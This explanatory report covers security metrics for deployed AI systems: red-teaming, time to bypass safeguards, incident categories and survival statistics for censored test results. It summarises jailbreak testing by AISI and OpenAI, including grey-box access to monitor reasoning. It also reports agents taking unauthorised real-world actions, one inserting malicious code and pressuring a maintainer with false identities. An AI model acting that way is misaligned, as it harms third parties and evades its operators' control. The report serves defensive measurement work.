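# Security metrics for deployed AI systems: what red-team frequency, time to bypass and incident response times show

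## The metrics, the systems and the government bodies that use them

Security metrics for deployed AI systems describe how people test a system, how much effort an attacker needs to defeat its protections, and how quickly its operator responds to incidents. Government bodies find these metrics in vendors' bids, the files of the companies they supervise, and the reports of their own test laboratories.

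One short list of them comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing the risks of AI, in January 2023. On 30 March of that year NIST released the first complete version of a companion, the AI RMF Playbook, which offers suggested actions for each outcome in the framework. The Playbook's chapter on measurement, NIST's *Measure*, has an entry on security and resilience, where NIST suggests that organisations track security tests and metrics and gives five examples:

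- "red-teaming activities": exercises in which authorised people or programs attack the system to find its weaknesses;
- "frequency and rate of anomalous events": how often a monitoring system flags an input, output or action as departing from expected use;
- "system down-time": how long the system is unavailable;
- "incident response times": how long the organisation takes to notice, stop, report and repair a problem;
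- "time-to-bypass": the effort that a stated kind of attacker needs for a first success against the system's protections, in hours, attempts or money.

Only the words in quotation marks are NIST's. The entry, which EPIC, a US privacy organisation, cites as Measure 2.7, does not define the five metrics or give units or thresholds for them. Two agencies can therefore both report an "incident response time" in good faith, even if one measures from the first harmful action and the other from when an employee opens a ticket.

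NIST left this gap deliberately. In its *Playbook FAQ*, which dates from the drafting stage, the agency explains that it keeps its suggestions "specific but not too granular" to avoid being prescriptive. The Playbook is voluntary, and NIST tells organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them. Elsewhere in the measurement chapter, NIST suggests that each organisation also define what system performance it will accept.

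The wording may also change. NIST has announced that it will update the Playbook after it revises the framework. The revision stems from the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the plan directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those subjects concerns security metrics. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations urged the Commerce Department to keep the framework's core structure and praised its voluntary approach. A body that puts Measure 2.7 into a contract or policy should still copy the text, note its date and add its own definitions.

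### What a deployed AI system consists of

The benefits agency in this example is invented, as are all its figures below. It has an assistant on its website. A language model produces the assistant's answers, and tools let it look up a claim, send letters and read documents that claimants upload. Claimants reach the assistant through their own accounts, and the assistant has its own account with permissions in the agency's case database. The whole system runs on servers that the agency or a vendor hosts.

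An assistant that can take actions in this way is an agent. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance that NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to the guidance, an agent system typically combines at least one generative model with software that gives it tools, and it may contain several sub-agents.

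The title of that guidance reflects a change in federal terminology. Since an executive order of autumn 2026, US agencies have written "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, explains in a framework for its examiners that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one, together with their promise and potential (OCC, 2026). A federal document on "SI systems" may therefore apply to an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

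"System" also has a broad meaning. In a December 2025 draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, NIST used it for stand-alone products, applications, infrastructure and even organisations that incorporate AI (Farmer, 2026, *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*). A vendor can therefore truthfully report a test of "the AI system" after testing the model alone. The benefits agency needs to know whether the test included the filters, the database permissions and the letter-sending tool. If the agency adds that tool a month after the test, the old result does not cover it. NIST asks organisations to document such differences between the test setting and the deployment.

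Four terms recur in everything that follows.

A safeguard is a measure that stops a deployed system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Examples include training the model to refuse, input and output filters, monitoring and account bans. At the benefits agency, one safeguard is a filter that blocks any answer containing another claimant's address.

A bypass is an attempt that gets past a safeguard, judged by a criterion the testers set beforehand. For example, they might count a complete address from the test records but not a street name alone. Without such a criterion, two testers can read the same transcript and disagree about whether a bypass occurred.

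A red team consists of people or programs authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses, for instance three contractors who spend a week trying to extract addresses from a copy of the assistant. Official definitions vary. A NIST glossary describes red-teaming as adversarial prompting or stress testing by human testers. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, described it as a structured effort using adversarial methods, often in collaboration with developers (Carnegie Mellon University, 2024). In their 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend red-teaming with both humans and AI systems. An agency that reports "50 red-teaming activities" may have held 50 expert exercises or run a script on 50 nights, and each would meet at least one official definition.

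An incident is an event in which a system was bypassed or attacked, or acted outside its authorised scope, with actual or possible harm. If the assistant posts a claimant's file to a stranger, that is an incident even if the letter comes back unopened. For agents that act without instruction, NIST, NSA and CISA have a separate category, the near-miss, for an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Anyone comparing incident counts from two organisations first needs to know whether each count includes near-misses.

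### Three routes to harm

Suppose the benefits agency's assistant emails a claimant's file to an outside address. The log shows that the assistant sent it but records little else.

A dishonest user may have talked the assistant into sending a file that was not his, which is misuse. Or a third party may have hidden an instruction in a document that an honest claimant uploaded, and the assistant followed it when it read the document. This attack is called prompt injection. It may also be that nobody asked for anything improper, and the assistant exceeded its authorised scope by sending the file outside to help complete a legitimate task.

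US agencies have begun to build their categories around these differences. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so an incident caused primarily by prompt injection is not a control incident. In a cybersecurity incident, the target is a system or its information. The two can overlap, as when an agent acting on its own breaks into someone else's computer. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* frames the question as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

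In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security vendor Mitiga objects that this definition leaves out actions caused by an injected instruction or a backdoored model. The objection is valid for anyone who counts only control incidents. But the three agencies also quote the older statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident, which includes unlawful threats to the confidentiality of information and violations of acceptable use policies. Under that definition, injected attacks and much user misuse would still be recorded.

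NIST may classify incidents differently. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering two parts for its revised guide to incident response. One would cover cybersecurity incidents, and a possible second would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The plan follows a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the workshop's results. NIST (2026) also has a draft taxonomy of attacks open for comment until 18 December 2026.

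While the official categories are still changing, it is safer to record the route of each incident in a separate field that allows "unknown" as an entry. Investigators will need that entry. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce.

The route matters because none of the five metrics covers all three routes automatically.

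| Metric | A user misuses the system | A third party attacks through content | An agent exceeds its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming activities | Yes, if the team plays a dishonest user | Only if the team plants material in what the system reads | Only if the team runs realistic tasks and looks for actions nobody requested |
| Time to bypass | Yes, if the test attacker is a user | Only if the test attacker works through documents or web pages | No, because there is no attacker to time |
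| Anomalous events | In part: misuse can resemble ordinary conversation | In part: network and login monitoring may miss it | In part: the agent may use permissions it really has |
| Downtime | Rarely: the service usually keeps running | Only if the attack or the response stops the service | Only if the action or the response stops the service |
| Incident response times | Only once someone notices | Only once someone notices | Only once someone notices |

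The empty cell in the table is time to bypass for agents that exceed their scope, but tests have already shown what such events look like. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions in the real world, spread across 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm. A rate per run, here about 8%, suits these events better than hours of attacker effort. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some of the providers' safeguards to see the agents' full capabilities, so the 8% is not a failure rate for products on sale.

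### Buyer, supervisor, tester

Switching off those safeguards made sense for a tester but would have been a poor choice for a buyer. Government bodies deal with AI systems in three roles, and in each role they use metrics to answer a different question.

An agency that buys and uses an AI product wants to know whether it will stay secure with the agency's own documents and permissions. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, advised the administration to require independent red-teaming of high-risk systems before federal agencies acquire them, and again during adoption and operation. The later tests are easy to drop once a contract is signed. Agencies also depend on vendors to tell them about incidents. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendor responsibilities.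 Without such terms, an agency may start responding to an incident days after its vendor does.

A supervisor assesses whether a firm controls its risks in proportion to what could go wrong, and whether its evidence is comparable to that of other firms. The OCC directs its examiners to a bank's ability to detect, contain, recover from and remediate failures, and to evidence that controls continue to work. It gives more weight to consequences than to technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may present greater risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By that reasoning, a two-hour response time could be acceptable for the drafting aid and far too slow for the transaction agent, so a single threshold for all AI systems would not suit both.

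Testers ask what their experiment has established and under which conditions. In draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST advises evaluators to first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). NIST also cautions in the draft that automated benchmarks work less well for evaluations that are dynamic or involve people. Red-teaming is usually dynamic and involves people, so the advice to state the purpose first applies to it even more strongly.

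If a vendor publishes a time of 40 hours to a first bypass, the buyer should ask whether the red team attacked the product with the buyer's tools connected. A supervisor can make little use of the figure until it knows that other firms' vendors assumed an attacker with the same skill, budget and access. A tester would want to know how many teams tried and how the vendor counted those that gave up without a bypass.

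### Activity, resistance, response and outcome

The items on NIST's list also measure different things. A count of red-team exercises measures the organisation's activity, time to bypass measures the system's resistance to attack, and incident response times measure how quickly the organisation responds. Nothing on the Measure 2.7 list directly measures outcomes, meaning harm such as lost or exposed personal data, wrong payments, injuries or lost money, although downtime comes close where the loss of the service is itself the harm. NIST includes injuries in the neighbouring entry on safety, among the statistics worth collecting, along with response times and downtime.

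The number of anomalous events fits none of the four kinds well. It rises when attackers are more active, but also when someone makes the monitoring system more sensitive.

The kinds of metrics differ in where their numbers come from. MITRE (2021) notes that metrics for cyber resiliency can be evaluated in a laboratory, in a test or in operation. Cyber resiliency is a system's capacity to keep working through attacks and recover from them. Resistance figures mostly come from tests, because real attackers do not report how long they spent. Response times can come from a drill or a real event, but staff who expect a drill will respond faster than they otherwise would. Figures for harm come only from systems in operation.

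NIST's measurement chapter asks organisations to establish construct validity, meaning that a test measures the concept it claims to measure. Running twelve red-team exercises a year is evidence of diligence, but it isn't a valid measure of how strong the safeguards are, because the red team can succeed in all twelve.

A year at the benefits agency shows how much the kinds of metric can differ. The agency holds its twelve exercises, its red team needs 40 hours for a first bypass, and staff contain every incident within half an hour of noticing it. During the same year the assistant misreads a task and sends 300 files to outside addresses, and nobody notices until a claimant complains in the ninth month. Every figure in the agency's report is still correct, including the half hour, because time to contain runs from detection and the nine months before it belong to a different metric, time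 to detect. The report would have shown the 300 files only if someone had been counting misdirected files. In a real case of delayed detection, according to the opinion piece in TechRadar, Anthropic disclosed that a fabricated tip one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

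## Designing a test of how long a safeguard holds

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed 10 minutes of expert time to bypass the safeguards of one advanced AI system and over 7 hours to bypass those of another released six months later. Both figures appear in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a December 2025 summary of two years of government testing. In each test, an expert posed as an attacker and tried to make the system answer requests for help with biological misuse.

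The expert was looking for a universal jailbreak, a reusable bypass that works on most harmful requests in a domain. A publicly known weakness was enough for the first system, but the second required a new attack. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so its tests differ in how much effort the bypass took.

AISI links the longer time to layers of protection that several companies have added, such as better safety training and real-time monitoring. But the figures also depend on decisions that testers make before they start, and a different choice on any of these can change the result from minutes to hours. Testers need to write down the version and configuration of the system, the harmful requests, the success criterion, the kind of attacker and their access, the unit, and what counts as working time.

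### Version and configuration

Developers often change the safeguards of a product without changing its name. Before it launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI used automated tools to search for universal jailbreaks. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the document in which the company reports its tests of the model, gives three results for this one attack:

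- with the blocking safeguards switched off, the attacker could solve 83.0% of the tasks, almost as many as the model solves without a jailbreak (83.6%);
- in OpenAI's first internal campaign, with safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0%;
- after OpenAI added further protections, it succeeded on none.

The statement "GPT-5.6 was tested against a universal jailbreak" would be true of all three results. The last one also covers only this attack. AISI tested the model's cyber safeguards in several rounds before launch and found other universal jailbreaks in every round.

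A test of the model alone can also end much earlier than a test of the whole product. In its April 2026 system card for the previous model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that persistent experts got the model itself to fail on biological requests. A separate classifier, a program that checks the conversation for prohibited content, identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. Testers who stop timing when the model fails would record a time to bypass here, while a test that ends only when a harmful answer reaches the user would continue.

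The same system card describes what can go wrong when the configuration changes during a test. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked because the version it received had a configuration issue. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the same account.

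The six-hour figure therefore applies to a configuration that OpenAI has since changed, and the test did not measure how long it takes to bypass the replacement. OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its external red-teaming campaigns. That is useful evidence about those jailbreaks, but it does not substitute for the retest that AISI could not complete.

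Testing and repair often alternate. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested several successive versions of Anthropic's "Constitutional Classifiers", and their findings led Anthropic to change the design. Because the safeguard changes during such a series, a time to bypass means little without a version number and a date.

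The type of account used in the test matters too. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's newer model GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Vetted security professionals can apply for more permissive access. Testers with new accounts, flagged accounts and vetted access may therefore each face different safeguards on the same day.

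A buyer can deal with most of this in the contract. The vendor should freeze the tested configuration and keep it available until the retest. Before the timed test begins, the testers should send the same few dozen harmless and borderline inputs to the test copy and the live product. If the responses differ noticeably, they can look for a configuration error before experts spend hours testing the wrong system.

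### Which requests the testers use

Xander Davies of AISI said in his conference talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team needed about 5 hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes to find one for other harmful categories on the same model. A vendor could publish either figure as the model's time to bypass.

AISI gives two reasons for such gaps. Companies design some monitoring for only one category, so it does not cover the others. Subjects with few legitimate uses are also easier to block, because the filter stops fewer honest users. Coverage can be uneven even within a category. AISI has seen systems answer some malicious requests directly, without any jailbreak. If a test set includes one of these requests, the time to a first harmful answer is zero.

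Who writes the requests also matters. OpenAI supplied the cyber requests for AISI's GPT-5.5 test. OpenAI also says, in an account of its work with the two government institutes, that AISI's tests of its biological safeguards use the company's policies to define misuse. This is a sensible way to find out whether a safeguard does what its developer intended, but it is less useful to a buyer whose main worry is outside those policies.

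The benefits agency from the previous section most fears that its assistant will give a claimant's address to a violent former partner. A general-purpose model would not ordinarily treat a street address as dangerous, and the vendor's test set may contain no such request. The agency therefore has to write its own test requests, preferably with the staff who handle these cases.

### What counts as success

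AISI describes success for its headline pair of systems as a high rate of compliance with requests the model had learned to refuse. It describes a stricter standard for its comparisons between providers, request categories and types of access, where the jailbreak must extract prohibited information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give it.

AISI warns that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, because compliance does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Useless instructions still count as a bypass in a test of compliance. Estimating actual harm from the number of hours a safeguard holds requires data from outside the test.

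The benefits agency can see the effect of the criterion in its own test. Its red team asks for the addresses of 20 fictitious claimants. After 20 minutes, the team gets one address. After 3 hours it has a method that works on 8 of the 20 requests, and after 9 hours the method yields 16 addresses, one of them wrong. Depending on the criterion, the agency could report any of the following:

- 20 minutes, if one correct address is enough;
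- 9 hours, if the method must produce correct addresses for at least half the requests;
- no bypass after 9 hours, if it must produce correct addresses for at least 80% of them, because 15 out of 20 is only 75%.

The agency should choose a criterion according to the harm it wants to prevent. The first criterion fits this case because one correct address can endanger a claimant. OpenAI believes that serious misuse in cybersecurity, by contrast, requires dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needed its own bypass, the attacker's work would be slower and much more expensive, so the company concentrates on universal jailbreaks in that domain.

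OpenAI and its outside testers judged attacks in two stages. The testers first used written rubrics to grade whether an attack produced prohibited output on several examples. OpenAI then checked whether the attack still worked on longer tasks in which the model acted as an agent. This saves effort because only attacks that pass the quick check are tried on the long tasks. The test report should give the time at which an attack passed each stage.

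Models can answer the same request differently on different tries, so the criterion should state how often an attack must work, for instance on three out of five tries. It should also state who judges doubtful answers.

### The attacker

An attacker model describes the skill, budget, access and persistence that testers assume an attacker has. AISI's times are for experts who search for jailbreaks as their daily work. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack on the system that took experts over 7 hours. It gives no figure, and there is no standard factor for converting an expert's time to a novice's.

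Experience with a particular product also shortens the work. OpenAI writes that many of its outside red-teamers return for launch after launch and build up knowledge and techniques. This helps them find weaknesses but makes results harder to compare over time. If the benefits agency hires the same firm two years in a row and the time to bypass falls from 12 hours to 6, the safeguards may be as strong as before, because the testers may remember what worked. The agency could ask the firm to put one new person on the job and record that person's time separately.

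Published knowledge of a weakness can shorten the time to bypass for all attackers at once. AISI's expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a known weakness, not counting the work of whoever discovered it. The same safeguards would probably have held longer if nobody had published the weakness. Test results should therefore include the date of the test and whether the successful attack was new.

The test also needs a limit on how long the team keeps trying. If the limit is 8 hours and the weakness takes 9 hours to find, the test will end without a bypass. The agency must set the limit in advance, because tests that end without a bypass have to be handled separately in the calculation.

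### The attacker's access

AISI tested GPT-5.6 with grey-box access, meaning it could see parts of the system that ordinary users cannot. OpenAI gave it the monitoring model's written reasoning, the exact wording of the policies, and immediate feedback on how the classifiers labelled each exchange. With this access, AISI often developed universal cyber jailbreaks within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's abilities on public benchmarks of offensive cybersecurity. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expects further red-teaming to find similar ones.

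OpenAI points out that real attackers do not have this access. An outsider with the same skills would probably need longer, though the published results do not show how much longer. Grey-box testing is a good way to find and repair weaknesses quickly, and OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations similar access for more than a month. Anyone who wants to measure how long an outsider needs should run the test without this access first, because testers who have seen how the filters react can no longer stand in for outsiders.

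Open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, are an extreme case. Whoever holds the weights can easily remove the model's trained refusals and run it without the additional monitors, and the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded. AISI found that attacks on open-weight models were much faster than attacks on well-defended closed models, and took about as long as attacks on closed systems from less careful providers or on request categories with weaker protection.

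One possible remedy is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this filtering was effective and selective for open-weight protein models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning, which is further training by someone who has the weights.

When an agency runs an open-weight model on its own servers, a visitor to its website does not control the agency's copy and still has to get past the agency's filters and permissions. However, the visitor can first practise attacks on a private copy. The red team should be allowed to do the same, or the agency will overestimate how long its product's safeguards hold.

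Dishonest claimants and outsiders who use prompt injection also have different access, so the agency needs to measure time to bypass in a separate test for each group.

### Hours, attempts or money

Expert hours are easy to understand, but Davies calls the time his team needs for an attack a "pretty rough metric" and says AISI is working on better ones.

Suppose a person gets past the agency's filter after 60 attempts and 5 hours. A script needs 6,000 attempts, but its operator spends only half an hour on it. The script therefore takes a tenth of the human work but a hundred times as many attempts. If the agency limits each account to 50 attempts a day, the person needs two days with one account, whereas the script needs 120 days with one account or one day with 120 accounts. Attempts are the better unit for judging that limit, and hours are better for judging how much skilled labour an attack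 takes. Testers can also combine the costs of labour, accounts and computing in one figure, provided they state the prices they used.

Expert hours are a poorer measure of effort when attacks are automated, because a machine can do much of the searching while the expert does something else. One example is the automated attack for generating universal jailbreaks that AISI announced in February 2026. Before the launch of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's automated search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. This figure covers the whole search, and OpenAI does not break it down by when each jailbreak turned up, so it can't be read as a time to bypass.

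A refusal rate also can't be converted into the number of hours a safeguard will hold, because a real attacker adapts after each refusal and will concentrate on whatever still gets through. OpenAI reports that, on its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the earlier family. This is a large improvement on that set. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which might eventually make such results easier to compare.

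### What counts as working time

Two testers at the benefits agency start at 9:00 on Monday. They both read about the assistant until 12:00 and attack it from 13:00 to 17:00. A script runs unattended overnight. At 9:00 on Tuesday they find that the agency's monitoring has locked their account, and they wait an hour for a new one. They resume the attack at 10:00 and get their first bypass at 11:00. They then spend until 12:30 checking that it works on the full set of requests.

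| What the agency counts | Time to bypass |
|---|---|
| Hours during which the testers attacked | 5 hours |
| Attack hours of both testers added together | 10 hours |
| Reading and attacking, both testers | 16 hours |
| Reading, attacking and waiting for the account, both testers | 18 hours |
| All work including the final check, both testers | 21 hours |
| From Monday 9:00 to the first bypass, including the night | 26 hours |

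All six figures are defensible, though the largest is more than five times the smallest. For comparisons with other tests, the agency should use the 16 person-hours of reading and attacking, and list the 16 hours of machine time separately. It should leave out the final check, which mainly makes the agency more certain of its result, unless the criterion requires a universal jailbreak. In that case, the check is part of meeting the criterion and should count.

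The hour of waiting is harder to classify. Locking an account is a safeguard that also delays a real attacker, unless he has a second account ready. OpenAI, for example, may restrict, suspend or ban accounts after repeated suspicious activity. If testers receive accounts that nobody can lock, the test does not measure this protection. The agency should record each lockout and how long a claimant would need to get a new account.

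Before the test, the agency fills in a sheet like this one:

| Choice | The agency's entry |
|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Release of 1 March with live filters, database permissions and letter-sending tool; frozen until the retest |
| Requests | 20 requests for the addresses of fictitious claimants, written by staff who handle protected addresses |
| Success criterion | One complete and correct address; the team also records when it reaches 10 and 16 |
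| Attacker | Two professional testers who have never worked on this assistant, up to 40 person-hours |
| Access | Ordinary claimant accounts, with no view of the filters' decisions |
| Unit | Person-hours; the log also contains attempts and machine time |
| Working time | Reading and attacking count; lockouts appear separately |

The sheet also works for figures from other organisations. If a vendor claims that its product held for 40 hours, the agency can ask the vendor to fill in the same seven rows. Any row the vendor leaves empty is a reason not to compare the 40 hours with the agency's own result.

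### Why one pair of systems is not an industry trend

AISI's figures of 10 minutes and 7 hours do not show how fast the industry is improving. Nor do they support a forecast of another fortyfold increase over the next six months, which would bring the time to about 280 hours, or seven working weeks. AISI writes that its report is not a forecast and does not aim to compare specific models or developers.

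The comparison covers two leading systems and one of the most heavily defended domains, biological misuse. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* follows it with "This progress is not universal." Some of the recent systems AISI tested still fell to basic, widely accessible jailbreaks.

Differences between systems of the same age are also large. Davies reports that his team took about 30 minutes to bypass the safeguards on some providers' latest models and about 5 hours on others. A gap that large means the choice of systems can determine whether safeguards appear to strengthen or weaken over time. Comparing a strong system from one year with a weak one from the next would make safeguards appear to be weakening.

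The later results do not extend the series either. AISI's six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 and its report of jailbreaks "within hours" for GPT-5.6 both concern cyber requests, and the GPT-5.6 testers had extensive inside access. The change from 7 hours to 6 therefore does not show that safeguards have become slightly weaker. AISI and CAISI's joint 2026 assessment of the open-weight model Kimi K3 covers the model's cybersecurity capabilities, not how well its safeguards hold.

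A buyer can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to bypass. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. A linear fit had an R² of 0.097, meaning it explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies describes the relationship as slightly positive. AISI believes the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort companies put into them. An agency that moves to a newer, more capable model therefore needs a new test.

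To find a trend, testers would have to examine many systems at each date, with the same requests, access and criterion for a bypass. They would also have to retest an old system each time, because attackers improve too. Suppose a product held for 6 hours last year and its successor holds for 6 hours this year. If the old product, unchanged, now holds for only 3 hours, the successor takes today's attackers twice as long to bypass, an improvement that the two 6-hour results alone would not show.

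## Calculating time to bypass when most attempts fail

The benefits agency now runs a larger test, hiring ten testers of similar skill and giving each 40 hours to extract the protected address of a fictitious claimant. They work separately and do not share what they find. Three succeed, after 6, 15 and 30 hours. The other seven use all 40 hours without achieving a bypass.

The mean of the three successes is 17 hours. If the agency reports this as its average time to bypass, it leaves out the seven testers whom the safeguards stopped. The mean can also fall when the safeguards improve. Suppose the agency strengthens its filters and repeats the test, and only the fastest tester succeeds, again after 6 hours. The mean falls from 17 hours to 6, although the assistant now stops nine testers instead of seven.

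Statisticians call the seven failures censored results. The agency knows that none of these testers succeeded within 40 hours, but it doesn't know whether they would have succeeded after 41 hours, after 400 hours or not at all. If it enters 40 hours for each of them, the mean is 33.1 hours, which is too low because this counts the end of the budget as a bypass.

| Summary of the same test | Result |
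|---|---|
| Mean of the successes only | 17 hours |
| Testers without a bypass after 40 hours | 70% |
| Median time to bypass | More than 40 hours |
| Constant-rate estimate | One bypass per 110 hours of work |
| First bypass by anyone on the team | 6 hours |

For the constant-rate estimate, the agency adds up all the hours, including those spent on unsuccessful attempts, and divides by the number of bypasses: 6 + 15 + 30 + (7 × 40) = 331 hours, and 331 / 3 is about 110 hours per bypass. The estimate assumes that every hour of work has the same chance of producing a bypass, whoever is working and however long that person has already tried. It is also imprecise because there were only three bypasses. Under the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval runs from one bypass per 38 hours to one per 535 hours.

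### The survival curve

A survival curve shows the share of attackers who still have no bypass after a given time. In symbols, S(t) = P(T > t), where T is the time an attacker needs. In the agency's test, S is 100% until hour 6, 90% until hour 15, 80% until hour 30 and 70% from then until hour 40. The median is the time at which the curve reaches 50%. The agency's curve never gets that low, so the agency can only report that the median exceeds 40 hours.

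Testers do not always stop at the same time. If one of the seven unsuccessful testers falls ill after 10 hours, the agency should neither discard her result nor pretend that she worked for 40 hours. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, updates the curve at each bypass and uses only the testers who were still at work just before it:

- at hour 6, one of ten testers succeeds, so survival falls to 9/10;
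- at hour 15, one of the remaining eight succeeds, so the agency multiplies by 7/8;
- at hour 30, one of the remaining seven succeeds, so it multiplies by 6/7.

The result is 67.5% instead of 70%. The method assumes that testers stop for reasons unrelated to their chances of success. If they quit because they see no way in, the curve will make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

The data also end at 40 hours. If the agency assumed a constant rate, it could extend the curve to estimate a median of about 76 hours, but no tester worked that long. The chance of success may fall over time because the best testers succeed early and leave the group, or it may rise as people learn how the assistant reacts. For repeated automated attempts, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows that survival need not follow a constant rate when the requests differ in difficulty.

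*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to AI agents that use tools. Their automated attacker tries up to ten strategies on each harmful task, with up to ten turns of conversation per strategy, and stops at the first success. The time to first jailbreak is the number of the strategy that first completes the whole task. If none of the ten strategies completes the task, the result is censored.

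The test used 176 English prompts, made from 44 tasks in four wordings each. Within ten strategies, the attacker succeeded on 85% of the prompts against the open-weight model Qwen3-Next, 60% against Gemini 3 Flash and 44% against GPT-5.1. The median number of strategies needed to bypass GPT-5.1 is therefore more than ten. All three models are older than the flagships of mid-2026.

Talokar and colleagues condense each curve into one number, the "Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery". They take the share of prompts on which the attacker has succeeded after one strategy, after two, and so on up to ten, and add up the ten shares. The result equals the average score per prompt, where a prompt scores 10 if the attacker succeeds with the first strategy, 1 if the attacker first succeeds with the tenth, and 0 if every strategy fails. A higher number means the attacker succeeds earlier or on more prompts.

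The agency can do the same with hours. Its three successful testers had 34, 25 and 10 hours left when they succeeded, and the other seven had none, so the average across all ten is 6.9 hours. In the repeated test, where only one tester succeeded, the average falls to 3.4 hours. This measure correctly shows an improvement, whereas the mean of the successes showed a decline. The agency can compare these scores only between tests with the same time limit.

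The scores also depend on the attacker. When Talokar and colleagues weakened the parts of the attacker other than the model that writes the strategies, the average score for harmful-task completion on Qwen3-Next changed little. It fell to 58.8%, from 69.7% in the original set-up, when they also replaced that model with a weaker one.

### Many attackers and the first success

The agency's team found a bypass after 6 hours, even though a single tester had a 70% chance of finding none in 40 hours. Each additional attacker adds another chance of an early success. If n attackers work independently, the probability that none has succeeded by time t is S(t)ⁿ, where S(t) is the probability that a single attacker has not. The chance of having no bypass after 6 hours is 90% for one tester, 35% (0.9¹⁰) for a team of ten, and close to zero for a team of a hundred. A public website can have far more than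 ten attackers, so the agency should report the team's time to first bypass alongside the curve for individual testers.

Adding attackers shortens the expected time to a first bypass without reducing the total hours of work. By hour 6, the ten testers had together spent 60 person-hours. At one bypass per 110 person-hours, ten attackers can expect their first success after 11 hours and a hundred attackers after about one hour, but the expected total is 110 person-hours in both cases. A time to first bypass is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the team, including the 7 hours that Davies gives for AISI's experts.

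Real attackers are rarely independent. Talokar and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 in seven languages. In any single language, the attacker succeeded on 44% to 53% of the prompts. An attacker who could use all seven languages would have succeeded on 77%. If success in each language had been independent, the figure would have been about 99%. The attacker evidently failed on some prompts whatever the language, so S(t)ⁿ overstated the advantage of trying seven times. Part of the increase to 77% also comes from trying more strategies, up to 70 across seven languages instead of ten in one.

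Attackers who share what they find, on the other hand, can do better than the formula predicts.

### When nobody succeeds

Suppose the agency repairs the weaknesses and pays for another 300 hours of testing, which produces no bypasses. The constant-rate estimate no longer works, because it would require dividing 300 hours by zero. The agency can still calculate how high the bypass rate could be.

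If the rate is r bypasses per hour, the chance of seeing none in 300 hours is e^(−300r). This chance drops to 5% when 300r is about 3, which makes r about one bypass per 100 hours. The agency can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n hours or attempts without a success, the upper limit for the rate at that confidence level is about 3/n.

One bypass per 100 hours is still a high rate. Ten attackers who spend 40 hours each could expect four bypasses between them. To rule out a rate above one per 1,000 hours, the agency needs 3,000 hours without a bypass.

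The rule only holds under several assumptions:

- **The rate is constant.** A hundred people who try for 3 hours each also produce 300 hours, but none of them will find a weakness that takes a full day. The agency should report the longest individual effort as well as the total.
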